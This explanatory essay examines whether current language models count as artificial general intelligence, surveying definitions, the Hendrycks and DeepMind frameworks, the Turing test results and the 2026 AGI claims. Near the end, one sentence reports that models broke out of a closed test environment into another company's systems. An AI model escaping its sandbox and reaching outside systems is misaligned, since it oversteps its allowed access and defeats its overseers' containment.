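# What capabilities would make current language models count as general intelligence?

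## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts well what comes next, and companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude around it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine's ability across the range of mental tasks people can do, though people disagree about how much ability is required. Two of the failings users of chat assistants know best are false statements and poor handling of long documents. This raises the question of whether a model that stopped making things up and could use any amount of text would be generally intelligent, and whether its everyday failings would go away.

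Whether the improved model would be generally intelligent and whether its failings would go away are separate questions. The first depends partly on what "generally intelligent" means, so two people who agree on every fact about the model can still answer it differently. The second depends on what people try to do with the model, and they can answer it without defining intelligence, by giving the model that work and checking the results.

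The answers can come apart in either direction. A pocket calculator, an example that Musser uses in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, is superhuman but narrow. It never invents a sum, and nobody calls it general. People, on the other hand, are the yardstick in most definitions of general intelligence, and people misremember, bluff and cannot hold a long novel in mind word for word. So accuracy does not make a system general, and a general system need not be accurate. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who did most to spread the term AGI, never meant it to imply freedom from limits: "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general," writes Goertzel in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*

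The strongest public models of late 2026 show a gap between ability and usefulness. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's new model solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and in 30 hours turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents a rival for coding, operating a computer and producing professional documents. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tested both models and four others on real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for an employee. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning very strong performance on some abilities and very weak performance on others.

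The evaluation group METR found a similar unevenness in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress has been fastest where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

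### The parts of a current system

A language model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that hold what the model has learned. In the main stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that the facts a model can recite are a side effect of learning to predict text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

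After training stops, conversations with users do not change a released model's weights, so its built-in knowledge has an end date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026 with knowledge that ends on May 18, six months earlier, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that many current systems learn only during training or within the text of a single session. These systems lack continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training has ended.

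Information too recent or too private to be in the training data has to reach the model through its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory. The company's flagship models hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, including the model's own output. Long-context use, which is harder than fitting a text into the window, means finding, combining and reasoning over information spread through a very long input. Anthropic warns customers that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

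Current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. They generate these reasoning tokens like any other output, one at a time, each based on the text so far. The tokens let a model break up a problem, try an approach and abandon it. They also take up space in the context window, and customers pay for them. Anthropic's software drops Claude's reasoning from earlier turns once the user asks something new, so that it does not pile up over a long conversation.

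*Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a model on its own as taking text in and putting text out, with no memory between calls. The model cannot open a file itself. The software around it, called the harness, opens files, passes the model its input, keeps its notes and runs its tools. One common use of tools is retrieval, which means fetching documents from a search engine or database and placing them in the context window. An agent is a model that works toward a goal in steps, using tools and receiving the results.

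### One request from start to finish

Suppose a tenant gives an assistant a 60-page lease and asks whether the lease permits subletting and whether the local law on subletting has changed since the tenant signed. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent uses to handle a request, and the same loop would work here.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It puts standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools first, then any notes saved from earlier conversations, and the tenant's question last.
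2. Software converts the prompt into tokens, each of them an integer that stands for an entry in the model's vocabulary. From these and its weights the model computes a continuation. The first tokens are reasoning: the answer depends on the lease, and the law may have changed since training ended.
3. The model then outputs a tool call, a structured request to open the lease. The harness opens the file and appends its text to the prompt.
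4. The harness sends the whole prompt, now much longer, back to the model. With the subletting clause in the window, the model can work from the actual wording and has no need to guess from what leases usually contain. It outputs a second tool call, for a web search on the current law, and the harness appends what the search returns.
5. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the tenant in place of another tool call. That message ends the turn.
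6. If the tenant asks a follow-up question, the harness sends the entire history again with the new question at the end.

The total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of calls, because each call resends everything before it. If every call adds 1,000 tokens, ten calls send 55,000 tokens in all and a hundred calls send about five million. OpenAI's harness keeps the old prompt unchanged at the start of the new one, so the server can reuse the computation it has already done on that part. The computation needed to run the model then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation.

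Reuse saves money but frees no space in the context window, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Past a set threshold, the harness uses compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a long session with a shorter version so work can continue. According to Anthropic's lesson on context, the shorter version may drop details. For example, the summary might record that the lease allows subletting with the landlord's consent but omit the 30-day notice period. Later answers would then miss the notice period unless the agent reopened the lease.

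If the tenant comes back a month later and starts a new conversation, the weights are unchanged and the context window is almost empty. The model can use information from the first conversation only if the harness saved it in notes and now inserts them at the top of the window.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In the walk-through, the tenant would get one if the model skipped the search and produced a plausible rule about subletting from its weights. Abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing, would be better. Anthropic attributes incorrect answers mostly to context that is missing, wrong or of low quality. That fits the skipped search, but it fits less well when the right clause is in the context window and the model misreads it or overlooks an exception forty pages later. Reducing false statements and improving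 long-context use therefore overlap, but a model could improve a lot at one and only modestly at the other.

It is also hard to say whether "the model" is intelligent, because the tenant's answer came from a model, a file reader, a search engine and the code that joined them. Burnell and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, recommend testing the system as a whole, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together, the parts may not separate cleanly, and a score for the model alone would not represent what people use. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also invalidate a test, since a quiz on historical events does not measure a system's memory if the system can search the internet. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the human comparison group the same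 tools.

For practical purposes, the whole system is the right thing to judge. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* argues that a strong model can do badly on long tasks without structured memory and ways to recover from errors, while a weaker model with a better harness can be more dependable. The choice is less clear when defining general intelligence, because judging the whole system means that a software update could make it generally intelligent without changing the model's weights.

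### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how self-replicating factories and advanced AI would affect war and the balance of power between states. Gubrud used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble people, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

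Few AI researchers noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2001 or 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel learned of the earlier use only some years after adopting the phrase. The book's account of AGI, which Burnell and colleagues quote, emphasized the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was created, which Gubrud's definition did not include.

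In the late 1990s, the best-known achievement in AI was Deep Blue, a chess program that beat Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. The phrase caught on because some researchers felt that the field had drifted into mastering single tasks and wanted a name for its original aim, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the phrase as a pejorative that cast everyone else's research as frivolous, although some of that narrow work later helped the field advance. Mitchell also describes how, as robots kept struggling to fold laundry and turn doorknobs, common definitions of the term narrowed to mental tasks, then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

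### Four tests and the people who reject them

Even the early definitions differed, with Gubrud's centred on replacing human labour and Goertzel and Pennachin's on learning. People now apply four main tests.

- Breadth: a system is general if it can take on an open-ended range of tasks, including ones that nobody trained it for, even if it does some of them poorly.
- Human profile: a system is general if it matches people on every major mental ability, so that a serious weakness in memory or social understanding, say, counts against it however well it does elsewhere.
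- Speed of learning: a system is general to the extent that it can pick up unfamiliar skills quickly, from little experience.
- Work: a system is general if it can do most paid work on its own, the standard behind OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that AGI had probably arrived, which Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

Some people reject all four. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. Gopnik thinks different problems call for different abilities, some of which work against each other. Young children's minds change quickly, which in her view lets them learn fast and flexibly but makes them poor long-term planners.

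Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has a different objection. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, he grants that language models are useful but doubts that it matters whether they are generally intelligent. The article gives an example from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model improved greatly on a set of visual puzzles meant to test flexible reasoning. Some researchers considered the result a breakthrough towards AGI, but in its more expensive setting, o3 could cost about $3,000 per puzzle.

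## The case that current models already qualify

Some people argue that current language models already count as general intelligence. They mostly rely on the test of breadth. They see false statements and poor handling of long texts as faults in a general intelligence, much as a bad memory is a fault in a person.

### The 2023 argument from breadth

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argue that the language models of 2023 were already generally intelligent. They admit that these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They start from the difference between narrow and general systems. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers had in mind. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments.

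A language model can attempt a task that nobody foresaw. The user describes the task or gives a few examples, and the model does it without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list it as one of five kinds of generality, alongside the range of topics, tasks, languages and media (such as images and sound) that models can handle. In one example from their essay, the user asks for "equiantonyms" and explains in the prompt that these are pairs of opposites with the same number of letters.

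"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" compares the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them and branch on a condition, so it had a wider range of uses than its predecessors. Later computers were far faster and more reliable and had far more memory, but ENIAC was already general-purpose. Users also find language models lacking in memory and reliability. If the parallel holds, better facts and longer context would improve an existing AGI rather than create the first one. The essay holds that correcting every flaw, including the ones people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a separate project.

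Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a narrower claim than their title suggests. It covers only information tasks that people can do, that someone can pose and answer in ordinary language, and that have measurable results. That leaves out a good deal of skilled work. For example, the quality of a new AI test's design is hard to measure, so the claim doesn't cover designing such tests, which METR found models do poorly. Agüera y Arcas has since put the point more strongly. According to the Poggio Lab at MIT, he argues in his 2025 book *What is Intelligence?* that language models are really intelligent and do not merely imitate intelligence.

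### The Nature essay and its three levels

In February 2026 the journal Nature published a fuller case by four scholars at the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they begin by arguing that a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every task, work the way a human brain does or surpass people. They say it does need breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas.

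The essay proposes no single deciding test. It sorts the evidence into three levels of increasing difficulty:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two levels. They do not require the third for general intelligence, because very few people reach it and the rest still count as intelligent.

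Models have since moved towards the third level too. In September 2026, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The society, which runs an academic conference on AGI, cautions that abilities spread across several systems do not make any one of them general. In this case, the model that found the proof was stronger than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, and Astra put the proof into a form that a computer can check.

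The essay's central inference, which it shares with the 2023 essay, has eight steps:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. No person is good at everything. A surgeon may be unable to read music or solve an equation, and nobody concludes that the surgeon lacks general intelligence.
3. People also misremember, fall for illusions and confabulate, which means that they fill gaps in memory with invented details they believe.
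4. So general intelligence cannot require mastery of every task or freedom from error.
5. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to confirm that they understand. People infer intelligence from conversation and problem solving.
6. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
7. Leading models supply that evidence across many subjects, often at a level that few people reach.
8. So leading models are generally intelligent.

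Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." This claim compares LLMs with individual people, and it would be much harder to defend if the standard were everything humans can do collectively.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a news site for philosophers, quotes the essay's answers to several objections. The essay says that models' false statements are becoming less common and that people also assert false memories with confidence. It answers the objection that models lack bodies by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and by imagining an alien that people know only by radio and would still call intelligent. Some critics say that models have no internal picture of the world, but the essay sets a modest requirement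 for having one, which is that a system can predict what would happen in different circumstances.

The essay grants that models do not set their own goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked. It also grants that models need far more examples than children do, but replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. That reply works for skills a model already has, but not when the model meets something new after training, because slow learning then limits what it can do.

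### What the Turing test adds

The essay's first level has direct experimental support. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. (The coauthor is Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the same university as Leon Bergen.) Interrogators chatted with both partners at once for up to five minutes and then named the one they thought was human. If they could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine about half the time.

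In the 1,023 games analyzed, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona, and 36% of the time when a minimal prompt asked it to convince the interrogator it was human. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56% with the persona and 38% without it. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time and never ended a sentence with a full stop. The prompt also told the model not to pretend to know a lot. This suited the test, because interrogators were more often right when they took a gap in knowledge as a sign of a human. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen point out that style cannot explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person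 typing at the same time. But they conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, not intelligence directly.

Their own figures support that conclusion. GPT-4o, a language model that could write software and translate between languages, won 21% of its games, about the same as ELIZA. A test that gives those two similar scores cannot measure breadth of ability. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that such experiments show only a generic likeness to people, in few-minute text chats with strangers. GPT-4.5's 73% is therefore good evidence that it can converse adequately, which is all that the Nature essay's first level requires.

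The 73% is also unrelated to a 70% figure in Turing's paper. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that Turing's figure was part of a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the pass mark.

### The announcements of September 2026

In September 2026 two technology executives also said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said "I think we're there" but left others to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

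In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as the arrival of AGI, but no such moment came. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, put it more bluntly, posting on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." Eleven days earlier, he had told investors on a call that AI had already achieved AGI "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point", according to Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*. The post was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

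Neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, as AGI Society observed the following week, and both sell the technology. Brockman pointed to Astra's scores on a set of puzzle games, but the organization behind the games said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Brockman knows OpenAI's models far better than any outsider, but nobody else can check the claim without a threshold. By contrast, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judged Astra against criteria the research firm had published in August 2025 and found that it met the lowest of four stages.

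### Does the argument establish generality?

The appeal to human error shows only that general intelligence does not require perfection. The same argument could be used to defend Deep Blue, the chess program, which could not hold a conversation, because no person can do everything either. Language models differ from Deep Blue in their breadth. The evidence for that breadth, given in step 7, was already substantial in 2023 and is much stronger now, so current models qualify by the test of breadth.

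Critics doubt that the comparison with human error is fair. In the Daily Nous discussion, Elisa Freschi objects that the word "hallucination" is misleading because a model that picks the wrong statistical association makes mistakes no person would make. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their answers are likely to be weak, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra fails at.

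David Duffy replies to Freschi that some neurological conditions produce comparable gaps in people. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, for instance, have severe trouble with memory, but Duffy does not think this shows that they lack general intelligence. This is a good answer to the claim that strange errors rule out intelligence. It gives less support to the claim that models match a typical person, since doctors treat these conditions as impairments.

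The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour is evidence of intelligence only when combined with knowledge of what produced it. A machine that looked up its replies in an enormous table covering every possible conversation could converse as well as a person, but nobody would call it intelligent. People credit one another with intelligence partly because they know that a human brain produced the answers, without help from a phone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that the Nature essay confuses performance on individual tasks with intelligence as a whole. He had also rejected the 2023 essay, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023).

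Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answered this kind of criticism by arguing that if a system passes a well-made test, how its makers built it should not matter, and that if passing is not enough, critics should improve the test. Maudlin would not accept that, because no test of outputs could expose the lookup table. But he grants that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, and a model that solves a problem nobody had solved before cannot have looked up the solution. The thought experiment proves that a system could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent, but it does not show that current models do.

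Maudlin has a stronger argument about how much a given performance proves. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do many related things that the exam did not cover. Developers can tune a model to the exam's types of question, so we can infer less about its other abilities from the same score. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded this in 2023. The Nature essay is right that people get credit for general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence", but with good reason. A person's known abilities are a guide to what else they can probably do, while a model with uneven abilities has to be tested on each one.

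Will Conner thinks the essay dismisses goals too quickly. On one plausible view, he writes, a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one area to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The Oracle of Delphi shows at most that something could be intelligent without goals of its own, not that it could be generally intelligent. The objection has since been weakened in part. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which required them to pursue a goal with a good deal of adaptation, although people had started the test.

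The remaining dispute is about definitions. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Nature essay, objects that the essay moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. Marcus says the essay redefines AGI to make its claim true. Gubrud's original definition partly supports him, since it required machines that could replace people in nearly all kinds of work. Current models fit Goertzel and Pennachin's later emphasis on learning better, because in-context learning partly satisfies it.

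Daniel Story argues that the essay shifts its standard. It starts from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then calls it biased towards humans to require tasks that involve a body. A definition that measures machines against people can hardly avoid that bias. One could reply that moving a limb is not a cognitive task, but then someone has to say which tasks are cognitive and check models against the whole list. The essay's three levels of evidence sample what models do well rather than covering the whole list, so a system could pass every item in the first two levels and still lack an ability that nearly every person has.

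## The case for matching the full range of human mental abilities

Supporters of the human-profile test list the main mental abilities of an ordinary adult and look for any in which a system falls far short. On the most detailed scoring of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 57% in 2025. It would have scored four percentage points higher if it had made no false statements and used long texts perfectly.

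### The levels of 2023

Two years earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had laid the groundwork in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023). They compared nine definitions of AGI, including Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument that the chatbots of the day already qualified. They agreed with the two that breadth is crucial, but thought a model also had to meet a standard of performance. In their view, a model that can write code or do mathematics, but can't do so reliably, is not yet general enough.

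Their framework therefore rates how well a system performs as well as how many kinds of task it can attempt. It has five levels of performance:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at or above the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every person

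From the second level up, the comparison group is adults who have the skill in question. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of literate people fluent in English.

Morris and colleagues place a general system at a given level if it reaches that level on most mental tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI". These models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did worse on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level they thought closest to most earlier ideas of AGI.

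They did not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, and they left others to build a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) still finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified and notes that no fixed procedure exists for revising the levels. The framework also classifies systems only as narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead grades generality in steps, one of which is success in most human mental task domains.

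If a system only has to do "most" tasks, it could reach the Competent level while lacking one major ability. But Morris and colleagues also proposed showing that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Two later frameworks organize the search for such tasks.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency," meaning breadth and depth. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who rejects the claim that AGI is already here, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists. The standard is what one educated person can often do, rather than the combined expertise of all such people. The definition excludes physical skills and does not predict which jobs a system could take over.

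For the list of abilities they turned to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human intelligence behind almost all major IQ tests that an examiner gives to one person at a time. Psychologists built it from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, and divides each of those into many narrow ones. (Psychologists disagree about whether a single general ability lies behind the pattern, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds a parallel split in the debate about language models.)

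Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each one 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. A score of 100% means AGI. The framework consists of task descriptions with examples, so anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. Passing a particular public test is usually necessary for credit but not sufficient, because automatic tests tend to cover only part of the ability being tested. Developers also sometimes train models on material very similar to a test, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword the questions or replace them with similar ones.

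| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe how the Cold War ended | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
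| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks tested are easy for people. GPT-5 got full marks in calculus but none for mentally rotating a shape or finding a path through a maze. Its largest gains over GPT-4 were in reasoning, mathematics and sound. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, because conversations did not permanently change either model.

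### What better facts and longer context would add

The detailed scores make it possible to work out what each improvement would have been worth to GPT-5, starting from its 57 points.

1. Ending hallucinations adds 4 points, for a total of 61. They belong to long-term memory retrieval, where one sample question asks about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. GPT-5 earned none of the four.
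2. Perfect use of long texts adds nothing. GPT-5 already had all 3 points for reading comprehension, which covers long documents, and both points for working memory in text.
3. Filling every gap in working memory adds 6 points, for a total of 67. Three are for visual tasks, two for sound, and one for combining the senses.
4. Complete lasting memory adds 10 points, for a total of 77.

That leaves 23 points. Speed accounts for 7 of them, vision for 6, sound for 4, reasoning for 3, fluency of recall for 2 and general knowledge for 1.

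The zero in step 2 comes partly from the scale, which stops at the level of an educated adult. A model that already reads long documents about as well as a person gains no points by reading them better. It can therefore get full marks even if its accuracy falls as the context window fills, as Anthropic warns. GPT-4 lost a point in reading comprehension, and Hendrycks and colleagues name its small context window as one reason it struggled with long documents. Longer context raised scores until models reached the human level.

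Step 3 would also change for someone who treats video as a kind of long text. The visual tasks include answering questions about an entire film, so a model that used long contexts better could earn some of those points if the improvement also applied to video.

Step 1 covers only facts that a model recalls from its weights. If a model misread a clause in the tenant's lease, that would lower its score for reading or reasoning, where GPT-5 already had most of the points.

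### Newer models

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and is several generations old, so the example shows how the test distributes its points but doesn't measure today's models. In August 2026, the project's website still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a full score for a newer model. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 running inside a harness to beat GPT-5, especially on memory, but this is an opinion, not a measurement.

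Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, went through GPT-5's missing points with the writer Laura Hiscott soon after the paper appeared. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sorted them by the kind of advance that each would need. They expected ordinary engineering to deal with most of them:

- Spatial reasoning was improving quickly. On part of a test called SPACE, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, against a human average of 88.9%.
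- Remembering the layout of a place had also improved, from 38.8% for GPT-4o to 59.7% for GPT-5 on a test called MindCube, though people still did better.
- Judging whether a video was physically plausible had barely started to work. The best models did only slightly better than chance.
- Hallucination varied between companies. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often and approached the human rate.

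The last item suggests that a different 2025 model might already have earned some of the four points in step 1. Khoja and Hiscott were otherwise optimistic, but they thought lasting memory would take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024.

Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. The forecast depends partly on how graders treat memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context and search as workarounds that hide missing memory, so a model with good notes might still get few of the ten points for memory.

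### Percentiles in place of a total

In March 2026, DeepMind published another framework, by Burnell and colleagues. Morris and Legg, who worked on the 2023 levels, also worked on this framework. Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover all of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people.

Their own list has ten faculties. Eight are basic:

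- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it
- executive functions, such as planning and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties at once.

To test a system, evaluators would first give it many tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks would stay private so that developers could not train on them, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample would represent the wider population, except that everyone would have at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school degree. Finally, the evaluators would calculate the percentage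 of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles that are not combined into a total score. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half of the sample on each. One at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks, because no sample captures everything that people can do.

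This design limits how much a model would gain from making fewer false statements. A model that makes things up would probably score lower in memory, which covers factual knowledge, and in metacognition, which covers awareness of what one does not know. Fixing the fault could lift it past the median on both. But if the model remained below the median in learning, its profile would still show that weakness, and greater factual accuracy could not offset it.

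The framework also removes the largest item, speed, from GPT-5's last 23 points. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it separately.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems. No current model appears to have a published profile, partly because many of the tests did not exist. Burnell and colleagues say the gaps were largest in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in a public contest for tests of those five abilities, with results due in June 2026.

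In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon describes simple games that test executive functions. In one, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model put five days into a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a mistake, and kept building. Some leading models also struggled with a second set of games, similar to a simplified Pokémon battle, which all five human testers found trivial. These results are useful evidence of a gap between models and people, but they cover only one of ten faculties, and five testers are too few to be a representative sample.

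### Legg's minimum and Hassabis's physics test

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes two levels of AGI. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. In December 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Since he was still forecasting minimal AGI, he evidently did not think that the models of the time had reached it.

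Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reserves "AGI" for a system with the full range of human mental abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he proposed. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The cut-off date ensures that the system cannot have read the answer, which is hard to guarantee with a modern exam. In October 2026, Hassabis reportedly expected AGI within two to three years.

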